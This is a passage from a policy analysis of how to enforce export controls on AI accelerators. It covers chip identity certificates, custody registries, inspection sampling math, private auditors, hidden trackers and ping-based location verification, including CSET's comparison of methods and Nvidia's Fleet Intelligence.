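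### What a legal requirement would have to settle

A law that simply required every AI chip to have a "unique identity" would leave so much undecided that a serial number on a sticker might satisfy it.

The law would first have to specify which component carries the identity. The processor package is the best choice because it does the controlled computing and is hard to take apart without damage. Accelerators can be removed from a server, and a technician could move a separate security chip from one circuit board to another, so both the server and the security chip are poor choices. The law would also have to define "processor". Google's Ironwood has two computing dies in one package, so it might get two identities if the rule applied to dies but only one if it applied to packages.

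It would also have to specify who issues certificates. The maker is the obvious choice because it controls the factory, but others could issue them too. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-center hardware, has a draft specification by engineers from AMD, Nvidia, Google and Broadcom that lets several organizations certify the same chip. For instance, a data-center operator can check the maker's certificate when a chip arrives and then issue its own. If someone later steals the maker's signing keys, the operator can still recognize the chips it has already certified. A regulator or registry could issue certificates in the same way, though it would still depend on the maker's honesty when it certified each chip.

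For export control, a chip's legal identity would have to rest on its permanent factory key. Chips that follow the draft can have several identity keys, and some of them change when an owner programs new values into the chip or installs different firmware. A certificate for such a key stops working after the change, and works again if the owner restores the old settings. This suits an operator who wants to know that nothing has changed, but if export control relied on such a key, an owner could make a chip look like a different one.

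Revocation needs its own rules, which the draft does not cover. Nvidia now decides when to revoke a certificate for its chips. A statute would have to specify whether BIS could order a revocation, what evidence it would need, and how an owner could appeal. A temporary hold may suit a missing chip better than a permanent revocation, since some missing chips are later found in a storeroom. Nvidia's service already has a category for temporary holds, and its software issues a warning when a certificate is on hold.

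Repairs raise a similar problem. If a technician replaces only a fan or power supply, the accelerator keeps its identity and the record doesn't need to change. If the accelerator itself fails, the supplier should register the replacement and mark the old identity as retired. It should also require the customer to return the old part or prove it was destroyed. Otherwise a customer could report a working H100 as dead, receive a new one and sell the first. Revoking the first chip's certificate would not stop a buyer in China from using it offline.

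Refusing service to an unregistered chip would probably not stop its owner from using it. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by IAPS, compares chip identity to the number that every mobile phone sends to its network. If the number is on a list of stolen phones, the network blocks the phone, which then loses much of its value. An accelerator in a private data center can run without such a connection. If Nvidia revoked the chip's certificate, the owner might lose access to confidential computing and to customers who demand attestation, but could probably keep training models.

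Refusal could have more effect if the maker required online approval before first use. The German chipmaker Infineon does something close to this. Its executive Erik Wood says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that a customer can take control of the chip's root of trust only by obtaining a certificate online. An accelerator could in principle work the same way and stay locked until someone registered it, but a smuggler could still activate it in Malaysia before sending it on. A stricter design would require the chip to renew its approval regularly and shut down if it could not. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warns in the same article that a power to disable chips remotely could create new security vulnerabilities, including the chance that someone untrustworthy gains control of it. The Chip Security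 Act raises the question of whether the government should be able to require such hardware.

Milder refusals can hurt honest owners too. Someone who buys used accelerators from a bankrupt start-up may have no registration papers, and a maker that also sells new chips has a commercial reason to make second-hand ones inconvenient. Nvidia's current terms already require a paid license from companies that use its attestation services in a commercial product. A law requiring attestation would need to guarantee access to it at a reasonable price, even if the maker stops supporting the chip or goes out of business.

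Refusing to answer would also throw away information. Nvidia's attestation service collects the internet address of each request and the unique identity of the chip. An address can be misleading, but a request about a missing chip suggests that the chip is still running and may lead investigators to whoever has it. But a cautious lawyer might read General Prohibition Ten's ban on servicing smuggled chips as covering attestation. The law could remove the doubt by allowing the maker to answer such a request and requiring it to report the request to BIS.

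## Recording who holds each chip

An accelerator's secret key can identify the chip but not its owner. Linking a chip to its owner requires a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held the chip, and where, from factory to disposal. A chip registry is a database that collects these records. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper on verifying rules about AI training, proposed an early version called a "chip owner directory", which would be updated as owners resold or damaged their chips.

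### What the record would contain

The first entry would come from the foundry. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, the blogger nacicankaya describes the electronic chip ID, an industry-standard number that the foundry burns into each die. It typically encodes the die's production lot, wafer and position on the wafer. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the package. The number isn't secret, so the registry would also need the chip's public key for remote checks.

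With a full list of what the factories made, investigators would know how many chips they should be able to find. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to the way inspectors account for nuclear material. It describes a registry as practical in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen plants could make chips more advanced than 14 nanometers as of 2023. An employee helping smugglers might still delete chips from the list. To prevent this, nacicankaya suggests that TSMC publish a hash of the list whenever it adds a batch. The hash would not reveal the IDs or how many there are, but the list would no longer match it if someone changed an old entry.

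Later events would each add an entry, as in this possible design:

| Event | What the entry contains | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | The chip's ID and model | The foundry and the designer |
| Assembly | Which chips are on which board, and in which server | The server maker |
| Sale | The old owner, the new owner and the date | The seller and the buyer |
| Installation or move | The address of the site | The owner and the data-center operator |
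| Repair | The ID of the chip removed and of its replacement | The repairer and the owner |
| Loss or theft | The date and the last known location | The owner, with a police or insurance report |
| Destruction | The ID of each destroyed chip | The recycler, after reading the IDs |

The buyer and the seller should both confirm a sale, because a smuggler who could record one alone might name a respectable company that had never heard of the chips. Disposal needs similar care, because an owner who has sold a chip to China can report it as scrap. Maarten Bron of Keysight warns in Semiconductor Engineering that someone might extract the identifiers from a retired processor and use them to disguise another one. The recycler should therefore destroy the processor rather than just erase its data.

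CNAS has drafted a simpler version as an addition to the EAR. The previous owner would report changes of owner or location involving a foreign party or place if they covered more than 100 items classified under 4A090 in three months. A spreadsheet would list each item's serial number, whether it was lost, its new owner and the operator of its new site. A move between two buildings of the same company would count, but a lease would not.

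Only the previous owner reports, so BIS would have to contact the buyer to discover an invented sale. The threshold would also let a company move 800 chips every three months without reporting any of them, if each item is a server with eight chips.

### One batch through four owners

Suppose a registry with confirmation from both sides is in place, and a server maker builds a batch of 200 servers with eight H100s each:

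1. The server maker enters the 200 servers and the IDs of the 1,600 chips inside them.
2. A distributor in Taiwan buys the batch, and both companies confirm the transfer of 200 servers.
3. A cloud company in the Philippines buys the batch from the distributor. Both confirm the transfer, and the operator of a data center in Manila confirms that 200 servers have arrived.
4. The cloud company secretly sends 64 of the servers to China. Nobody makes an entry, so the registry still places all 200 in Manila.
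5. A year later, the cloud company sells its business to a competitor and enters a transfer of 200 servers. The competitor counts them and confirms only 136.

Server number 17 is one of the 136, so its entries match through all four owners. For the 64 missing servers, the seller recorded the final transfer but the buyer did not confirm it. The last sale that both sides confirmed was from the distributor to the cloud company, so investigators should start with the cloud company.

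The false record in the registry went undetected for a year because such records are discovered only when an honest buyer or an inspector counts the hardware. The cloud company could have delayed discovery further by continuing to record the 64 servers as its own or by selling the batch to another front company willing to confirm all 200.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes holding the last recorded holder responsible for a diverted chip. A distributor would then have a strong reason to insist that its buyer confirm every transfer. The rule would do little to deter a shell company with no assets, and neither would a fine.

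In the Megaspeed case, a registry could have shown which 50,000 or so chips Nvidia failed to find and who last confirmed having them. It would have helped less in the alleged Super Micro scheme, where the false paperwork already named Company-1 as the holder. Someone would still have had to compare the IDs in the registry with the machines in the warehouse.

### Who would keep the record, and at what cost

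Chip designers could start a registry more easily than anyone else. Convergence Analysis, a research group, estimated that Nvidia and AMD had over 95 percent of the market for high-end AI chips, so only two or three companies would need to cooperate to register new chips. But Nvidia would then learn about every resale of its chips, including sales that compete with its new products. It would also have to report evidence against its own customers.

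BIS can punish false entries, and the Chip Security Act would give it the power to keep such a record. However, it has had trouble keeping track of far fewer items. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong over five years, or about one check for every 14,600 exports. BIS had left 99 of the 642 cases open, and in 23 of those nobody had carried out the check. Managers learned of this only from the auditors, because their computer system can't alert them to overdue cases. A registry of millions of chips would need much better software.

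An independent body could hold the data instead of Nvidia or the government. A reseller could ask it whether a used chip belongs to the person selling it, and get a yes or no without seeing the earlier owners. BIS could see the chip's full history during an investigation. The body would need funding and legal power over owners in many countries. Some proposals would use a blockchain, a shared ledger that makes it hard to change old entries secretly, but a company could still make a false entry.

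A registry's costs look small compared with the price of the chips. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) estimated that BIS could set up a registry and test it with some of its existing inspections for less than $1 million. A full program that could inspect 30,000 chips would cost $10–12 million a year, mostly for 33 staff. With a million exported chips, that is about $11 per chip, while an H100 costs around $25,000. The estimate excludes companies' own reporting costs.

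Analysts disagree about whether BIS could require reports on sales between two foreign companies. Convergence Analysis thinks this would take a drastic expansion of the foreign direct product rule, while CNAS thinks existing powers are enough. CNAS seems to be right, since the EAR already cover reexports and in-country transfers of AI chips. But Convergence Analysis also expects allies to object, and having the legal power wouldn't prevent that. For example, a German company selling used servers to its neighbor would have to tell the American government about a sale that needs no license.

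### Trade secrets, small resellers and used chips

A competitor or foreign spy who broke into a full registry could learn how much computing power each AI company owns and who each distributor's customers are. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) acknowledges that tracking chips would greatly expand what governments can see, and suggests limiting the tracking to certain chips or quantities.

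Foreign customers may also dislike reporting to Washington. In Dataquest India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the technology trade group ITI objects to any requirement to report what tasks American chips are running, saying this would add to other countries' worries about privacy and security. A custody record would still list owners and addresses, though it doesn't need to include what the chips are running.

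CNAS expects the burden on small resellers to be manageable because they sell few enough chips to report by hand. Its 2023 proposal would exempt purchases of eight or fewer chips from inspection, as long as such purchases remain a small part of the market. If the exemption also covered registration, a smuggler could buy 1,600 chips in 200 unrecorded orders. To prevent this, someone would have to recognize that the buyers were connected, and sellers face the same problem when they check ownership.

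The second-hand market may be harder to cover. A new registry would have no history for chips already sold, and would have to rely on many owners' unverified statements about where those chips are. A gap in the record could later make a lawfully owned chip hard to sell. One solution would be to let owners register older chips after an inspector has read the chips' IDs.

### How prescription-drug tracing has worked

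The United States has already tried to trace medicines through many middlemen. Congress passed the Drug Supply Chain Security Act in 2013, mainly to keep counterfeit, stolen and contaminated medicines away from patients. Under the law, each package carries a barcode with a product number, serial number, lot number and expiration date, according to the consultancy Freyr. Manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies must pass this information on electronically when they sell a package. They may trade only with authorized partners and must investigate suspicious products. The government has no central database, so investigators reconstruct a package's history from the companies' records.

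The full system was due to start on November 27, 2023, ten years after the law passed. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave companies another year to get their systems working, which its *Drug Supply Chain Security Act Exemptions* (2024) calls a "stabilization period". Small pharmacies have received further extensions. The latest, which the FDA announced in August 2026, exempts companies with 25 or fewer pharmacists and technicians from some requirements until November 27, 2027 (ArentFox Schiff, *A Refill on Relief*). The agency is still studying whether these pharmacies can trace individual packages. The pharmacies already have to check their trading partners and investigate suspicious drugs, as NCPA's *Pharmacies speak up on DSCSA* (2026) points out.

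This experience suggests that small resellers may not cope as easily as CNAS expects. It also suggests that a chip registry should start with designers, server makers and large data centers instead of waiting until every reseller is ready.

Government tests of drug tracing had mixed results. In 2018, the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) looked at 40 pharmacies and other dispensers and found that 26 had received all the required information and two did not know about the law. Twenty-five of the 40 did not review the information when they accepted drugs (FDAnews 2018), and records can't reveal much if buyers don't compare them with deliveries.

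The HHS Office of Inspector General then tried to trace 44 drugs back to their manufacturers and succeeded with 37. The other seven attempts usually failed because documents were missing or didn't match, and one wholesaler refused to provide any (Brennan, 2020, *OIG Finds Most Drugs can be Traced Through Supply Chain*). The office could not follow the physical movement of 21 of the 44 drugs, because the law doesn't require companies to record shipping locations or the logistics firms they use. Both tests took place before the 2023 deadline, so they don't measure how well the full system works.

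A chip registry needs to cover the forwarders and warehouses that handle chips, as well as the owners. In the Super Micro case, a logistics company that never owned the servers allegedly repacked them for China.

Chips would be easier to trace than drugs in some ways, because fewer factories make them and each one is worth far more. But drug tracing mainly keeps bad products out of the supply chain, and an honest pharmacy benefits from checking what it receives. Chip tracing has to stop good products from leaving the supply chain, and a buyer in China has no reason to care about a missing entry in a chip's record. The record also has to continue for years after the chip reaches the data center, while drug tracing can largely stop at the pharmacy.

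### Checking the record against the hardware

Inspectors don't need to see every chip to find out whether a registry is accurate. Suppose that a share d of the chips are missing from their recorded locations, and that an inspector checks n chips at random. The chance that a single check misses the problem is 1 − d, so the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − d)^n. The probability P of finding at least one missing chip is therefore:

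P = 1 − (1 − d)^n

If 5 percent of the chips are missing, 59 checks give about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. The same chance takes about 299 checks if 1 percent are missing, and about 2,995 if 0.1 percent are. The total number of chips makes little difference. If 1 percent are missing, 299 checks are enough whether the registry lists 100,000 chips or 10 million.

CNAS used the same formula in 2023 to calculate how many checks BIS would need to detect that 10,000 chips out of a million were missing. For 90 percent confidence, BIS would need 229 checks, or about 460 a year if it repeated them every six months. With 10 million chips in the registry, the same 10,000 would be 0.1 percent of the total, and BIS would need about 5,000 checks a year.

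A sample this small would probably miss the 64 servers from the earlier example. A million chips would fill 125,000 eight-chip servers, so the 64 would be about 0.05 percent of the total, and inspectors would need about 5,850 random checks for a 95 percent chance of finding one. But the 64 servers are 32 percent of the cloud company's batch, so eight random checks at its data center would give the same chance. This is a good reason to inspect risky buyers more often, as CNAS also recommends.

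The formula assumes that an inspector who picks a missing chip will discover that it is missing. This assumption can fail if the owner gets the list of IDs in advance. With 59 checks and 5 percent of the chips missing, the inspector will pick only about three missing chips on average. The owner can borrow those three back, or move them from another site, and pass the inspection.

To save money, CNAS suggested having owners mail the selected chips to a nearby US government office. It argued that removing chips for inspection would cause little disruption because data centers already replace far more chips due to failures. The deadline for mailing the chips would have to be too short for an owner to bring one back from China. That may be hard to achieve because a flight from southern China to Manila takes only a few hours.

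Staged equipment causes a similar error. If replicas deceive the inspector nine times out of ten, a 5 percent shortfall looks like 0.5 percent, and the number of checks needed rises from 59 to about 598. If replicas always deceive the inspector, no number of checks is enough. An inspector can reduce both risks by arriving unannounced, choosing the servers on the spot and testing the chips' electronic identities. Visiting all of a company's sites on the same day would also stop the company from moving servers between them.

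Sampling from the registry can't find chips that were never in it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore also proposes random inspections of data centers for unregistered groups of chips, and of factories for unregistered production.

BIS's current checks, by contrast, target shipments that staff consider risky. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which deals with Russia and Belarus, reports that staff also notify foreign governments or companies before the visit. Targeting risky shipments is a sensible way to catch violators, but the results can't show what share of all goods is missing. Staff also chose shipments differently, with one person looking back 12 months and another up to five years. Of 676 checks, 94 ended as "unverified", a rating BIS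 uses when, for example, an inspector can't find the business or get inside. A sampling program would need a rule for such cases, because counting them as passes would reward owners who keep inspectors out.

### Video checks and private auditors

An auditor could inspect a data center remotely by asking someone there to walk through it with a camera. Avellar considers this cheaper than an in-person inspection but easier to fake, either by staging the scene or by generating the video with AI. The auditor can make faking harder by choosing the racks during the call and requesting live responses from the chips in them. But replicas that can fool an auditor on site could also fool one watching by video. Avellar suggests using video or on-site checks when a chip's measured location looks wrong.

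Another proposal would pay private companies to do the inspections. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* notes that BIS conducts only about 1,500 end-use checks a year for all the goods it controls, and proposes that importers of certain goods be required to hire a BIS-accredited auditor. The auditors might be accounting firms, testing companies such as SGS or TÜV, or new specialists. They would visit data centers, count the servers, examine a few at random, and report any evidence of a violation to BIS. BIS could make hiring an auditor a license condition, or waive the license requirement for importers who hire one.

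Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of any particular chip within six months. This is a more ambitious goal than finding one gap somewhere in the registry. Relatively few visits would be enough because most chips are in large data centers, which auditors would visit more often. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or roughly $3,000 per visit. BIS would need 6 to 14 staff to run the program.

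The main weakness is that the importer chooses and pays the auditor, so a lenient auditor might attract more customers. One of the Super Micro defendants allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor. Under the proposal, BIS would approve each auditor's plan and could penalize firms that didn't follow it, but an auditor could make every planned visit without looking closely. BIS could reduce this risk by assigning auditors to importers and occasionally repeating their inspections.

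### Trackers hidden in shipments

American authorities have also followed some shipments without relying on anyone's records. Reuters' *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025) reported that they had secretly put location trackers in shipments of AI chips that they thought were likely to go to China. Two people with direct knowledge of the practice told Reuters that it applied only to selected shipments under investigation. Other sources, who work in the supply chain, said the trackers were usually in the packaging. In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers themselves.

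Investigators have used tracking devices for decades. In 1985, customs officers with a search warrant put one in a crate of export-controlled equipment from Hughes Aircraft. A source told Reuters that agents sometimes get a judge's warrant and sometimes only administrative approval, although a warrant makes it easier to use the results in court. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* argues that the government needs either a warrant or the company's consent. It cites *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case about a GPS device on a suspect's car. The seller may not know about the tracker. Nvidia says it does not install secret tracking devices in its products.

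A tracker can show that a shipment went to Shenzhen when its papers listed Kuala Lumpur, which is direct evidence of diversion. But smugglers know that shipments may carry trackers. Two resellers in China told Reuters that they regularly searched diverted servers for them. An affidavit in an American criminal case from August 2025 quotes a message telling one of the defendants to "look for it carefully". Repacking servers in new boxes, as allegedly happened in the Super Micro case, would also leave behind any tracker hidden in the original packaging.

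## Verifying where a chip is after export

Unlike a hidden tracker, a chip that can sign messages can keep providing evidence of its location after it reaches a data center, as long as it stays online. Ping-based location verification times the chip's signed reply to a trusted server. Signals have a maximum speed, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server.

### How a reply limits the distance

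Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in empty space. A message that takes t milliseconds to reach the chip and return has covered at most 200t kilometers, and the chip can't be more than half that distance away:

greatest distance in kilometers = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose an H100's owner says the chip is in Malaysia, and the verifier has a server in Singapore. Such a server is called a landmark in proposals for location verification.

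1. The landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock at 8 milliseconds and checks the signature.
4. The chip must be within 100 × 8 = 800 kilometers of Singapore.

Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, and the mainland is further, so the chip is not in China. Erich Grunewald writes in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away". A customer with a radio or satellite link could send signals faster than fiber allows, at up to 300 kilometers per millisecond. That would raise the limit to 1,200 kilometers, which still excludes China.

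A slow reply proves very little about where a chip is. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere from the next building, on a badly connected network, to Shanghai, 4,000 kilometers away. A smuggler can add delay to make a chip look farther away than it is, but he can't make the signal travel faster than light, so he can't make the chip look closer unless he has the chip's key.

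Timing also reveals when a replica is forwarding the verifier's question to the real chip in China, which an ordinary identity check would miss. If the replica is in Manila and the chip is in Shenzhen, forwarding adds at least 11 milliseconds over fiber. A landmark in Manila that normally gets an answer within 2 milliseconds would detect the delay.

The landmark has to be close enough to the chip. The table gives approximate straight-line distances for five cities where a verifier might put a landmark.

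| Landmark | Distance to mainland China or Hainan | A fiber reply excludes China if it takes less than |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2,000 km | 20 ms |
| Manila | 1,050 km | 10.5 ms |
| Bangkok | 830 km | 8.3 ms |
| Taipei | 180 km | 1.8 ms |
| Hanoi | 140 km | 1.4 ms |

A single landmark in Singapore could not show that the 1,600 chips in the earlier example, which the cloud company says it keeps in Manila, are outside China. Manila is about 2,400 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply would take 24 milliseconds even over a perfect connection, and southern China is also within that distance. If 64 of the company's 200 servers had gone to Shenzhen, the 512 chips inside them would respond to a landmark in Manila too slowly or not at all. The verifier could then start investigating at the next check, whereas with custody records alone the loss would have gone unnoticed for a year.

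Several landmarks can narrow the area further, because the chip must lie inside the circle around each one. A reply that takes 8 milliseconds to Singapore and 1 millisecond to Kuala Lumpur puts the chip within 100 kilometers of Kuala Lumpur.

### Detours and processing time

Replies take longer than the straight-line distance suggests. Cables follow coastlines and roads, and internet companies sometimes exchange traffic far from their customers. A message between two networks in Manila might travel through Hong Kong and back, which adds more than 20 milliseconds even if the chip is a few streets from the landmark. An honest owner would then be unable to prove that the chip is nearby. The verifier could fix this by putting a landmark on the same network as the data center, but it would need more landmarks to cover all its customers.

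Congestion also adds delay, which varies from moment to moment. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* warns that treating congestion delay as fixed causes false alarms, and suggests measuring two parts of the delay separately. A simpler method is to send many pings and keep the fastest reply. If 50 replies range from 8 to 45 milliseconds, the 8-millisecond reply sets the limit on how far away the chip can be.

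The chip also needs time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometers to the limit, so if a chip takes 5 milliseconds to sign, the limit can never be below 500 kilometers. The verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but then someone could extract the key and put it in a faster computer. If that computer signed in 1 millisecond, it could be up to 400 kilometers beyond the calculated limit. A safer design would subtract only the shortest time in which any computer could sign.

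Some systems estimate a chip's position from how long messages usually take, instead of only ruling places out. IAPS, whose 2024 report on location verification favored timing over other methods, puts the accuracy of such systems at roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometers, depending on the algorithm. These estimates are easier to fool, because someone with a private fiber line, which has no congestion and few detours, can reply faster than the system expects and make the chip seem closer than it is. Relying only on the physical limit on signal speed avoids this problem, because private fiber can't exceed that limit.

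For this reason, the report separates finding a chip anywhere from the narrower problem of showing that it isn't in a forbidden country. It considers the narrower problem ready for a practical solution, while the general one still has several unsolved difficulties.

Timing can't identify the building a chip is in. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which corresponds to a timing error of about a third of a millisecond. A data center in the Malaysian state of Johor can be less than 20 miles from one in Singapore, so the verifier might not be able to tell which country the chip is in. This limit matters more for checking an address in a registry than for detecting diversion to China.

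A sudden change in response time can also be a clue. If a chip that has responded in 2 milliseconds for months starts taking 15, someone may have moved it, although IAPS notes that a change in the data center's connections could have the same effect.

### CSET's comparison of methods

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by the CSET researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares five categories of methods for verifying a chip's location: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation mechanisms, which include GPS, topology-based methods and pings. Feldgoise told Tavenner that an effective method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. All the others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

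The table shows CSET's verdicts, with an obvious way to cheat each method.

| Method | How it works | A way to cheat | CSET's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the site | Show the inspector replicas | Passes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends selected chips to an inspector | Bring the selected chips back from China | Fails |
| Video inspection | Someone at the site shows the chips on camera | Stage the scene or generate the video | Fails |
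| Inventory management tools | Software on the customer's servers lists their chips | Alter the software's reports | Fails |
| GPS | A receiver calculates its position from satellite signals | Broadcast false signals | Fails |
| Topology | The verifier infers the location from nearby networks | Route the connection through another place | Fails |
| Ping | A landmark times the chip's signed reply | Extract the chip's key and leave it in a permitted country | Passes |

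GPS shows why CSET did not judge methods on accuracy alone. It can locate a receiver to within a few meters under good conditions, but IAPS estimates that faking its signals can cost as little as $200. The signals also don't pass easily through a data center's walls. Topology-based methods can be accurate to between 50 and 500 meters in cities if the device can detect cell towers or wireless routers, but an AI chip would generally need an added antenna to do so. Locating a chip by ping is much less precise, but the result is much harder to fake.

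A method can meet all four criteria and still be defeated. The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly deceived physical inspectors with replicas, and a ping is reliable only if the chip's key stays secret. CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets the criteria, which would allow for new ones.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare pings with physical inspections, modeling each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario, not just on average, so the ranking did not depend on which of the tested assumptions they used. But the simulations had to assume how often smugglers would evade each method, and there is little experience of using pings against real smugglers.

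IAPS estimates that a software-only ping system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Spread over a million chips and four years, $1 million is 25 cents per chip per year, a tenth of Grunewald's estimate for inspections by private auditors. A ping system can also check every chip daily, while an inspector sees only a sample on one visit.

This comparison leaves out the cost of following up on failed checks. Suppose 1 percent of the million chips never answer quickly enough, and these 10,000 chips are in 100 data centers. Visiting each site once for $3,000, roughly the cost implied by Grunewald's estimate, would cost $300,000, more than running the ping system for a year. False alarms could therefore add substantially to the total, although it would still be well below the cost of relying on inspections alone.

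CSET concludes that the most effective approach would probably combine a ping system with a small number of physical inspections. Inspectors can use the pings to choose which data centers to visit, then look for replicas or small computers answering in place of the chips. Feldgoise says the main benefits would be leads for investigators and higher costs for smugglers. He expects those costs to make some smugglers give up, but says the exact number is unknowable.

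### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already offers a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that does part of this. The company announced it in December 2025 as a way for data-center operators to keep their chips running efficiently, and now also presents it as a defense against smuggling.

The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to Nvidia's introduction to Fleet Intelligence, the agent collects data about the server, its accelerators, the links between them and the network, including power use, temperature, memory errors and how busy each chip is. The agent sends the data to a free cloud service that Nvidia runs, where the customer can view all its chips on a dashboard. The agent can't change the server's settings, and Nvidia has published its source code so that customers can see what it collects.

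The agent also runs the identity check described earlier, every day or on demand, and reports whether each chip passed. The check doesn't work on Hopper chips, so the agent's data on an H100 or H200 come without signed proof that the chip is genuine.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence uses server telemetry and communications latency (the delay that a ping measures) to assess whether chips are at authorized locations. Nvidia's introduction doesn't explain how the tool turns these data into a location, so it is hard to judge how easily an owner could falsify the estimate. Telemetry comes from software on the customer's own server, so a dishonest customer could alter it. If the tool relies mainly on telemetry, it resembles the inventory software that failed CSET's test, but if it relies on timed replies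 signed by the chip itself, it is much closer to the pings that passed.

Nvidia originally announced Fleet Intelligence as an "opt-in", "customer-installed" service. This suited operators who wanted to find failing chips, but smugglers had no reason to sign up. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out accelerators. It said customers could use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud providers in the region reportedly had to join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners.

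The new requirement covers cloud providers outside the United States, the type of company, like Megaspeed, that could divert chips on the largest scale. But Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. Other customers can apparently still choose whether to install the tool. A shell company like Hao Global, which bought chips for resale and rented out no computing power, might not have to use it.

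Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, while Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000. It provides no information about unenrolled chips. To notice that such a chip is missing, Nvidia would have to compare the enrolled chips with a full list of what the customer bought, including purchases from server makers and resellers. Without that comparison, a company that bought 1,600 chips and enrolled 1,088 could have a perfect record on the dashboard.

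### Demonstrations by others

Researchers outside Nvidia have shown that the timing method works on Nvidia's chips. Transformer and the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* both refer to demonstrations on H100s. These demonstrations are useful because Fleet Intelligence does not offer attestation for the H100. But a demonstration with a cooperative owner doesn't show how the method would perform against an owner who wants to cheat.

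ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* proposes a similar system that combines the chip's identity with "Ground Truth" servers in known places. GeoComply sells location-checking technology and would benefit if it were required, but CSET and IAPS recommend the same basic method.

A ping system probably wouldn't need new hardware. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that a firmware update could add the function because the chips already have the necessary communication hardware. Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff privately told him "of course we can do this" about chip tracking but never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). An industry group that includes Nvidia had called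 tracking mandates "potentially infeasible".

### Offline chips and borrowed identities

Pings, like identity checks, fail on chips that their owners keep offline. Supporters of location checks reply that a missing response is still a useful lead. If 512 of a customer's 1,600 chips stop responding, the verifier knows which customer to ask and roughly when the chips disappeared, even if it doesn't know where they went.

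This works only if honest customers normally keep their chips connected. Some banks, laboratories and armed forces isolate their data centers from the internet. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, suggests periodic on-site audits for these data centers. Such an exception would be reasonable, but a smuggler could claim it too. The first audit should take place soon after the chips arrive, before an offline customer has had a year to send them elsewhere.

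A more capable smuggler could extract a chip's key and put it on a small computer in Manila. That computer could sign each reply quickly while the chip itself ran in Shenzhen, and the landmark would wrongly place the chip in Manila. As with identity checks, this would be expensive on a large scale because the smuggler would have to extract a separate key for each chip.

Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by its physical characteristics instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognized chips it had measured before with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. The method would have to stay reliable across hundreds of thousands of chips as they age and run at different temperatures. If taking the fingerprint is slow, the verifier must also find a way to link it to a fast reply, because 10 milliseconds of added delay would increase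 the chip's maximum possible distance from the verifier by 1,000 kilometers.

An owner can also interfere with the network instead of the chip. According to AI Frontiers, added delays would probably produce a suspiciously broad range of possible locations, which might cover the whole world. A regulator could treat that result as a warning sign, but should first check for ordinary network problems, since a poor connection can look much the same as deliberate interference.

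Location checks also don't show who is using a chip, as Hoefer (2025) objects in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*. A chip in Malaysia that trains a model for a Chinese military contractor would pass every ping. CSET accepts this limit. Timing addresses physical smuggling, but the data-center operator still has to check who rents its computing power, as the November 2026 rule in effect requires for large Chinese customers. Hoefer also argued in May 2025 that tracking every advanced chip was not viable at the time. The H100 demonstrations and Nvidia's plans have since weakened that argument, although nobody has yet run a secure ping system on anything close to all exported chips.

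### Privacy, security and lost sales

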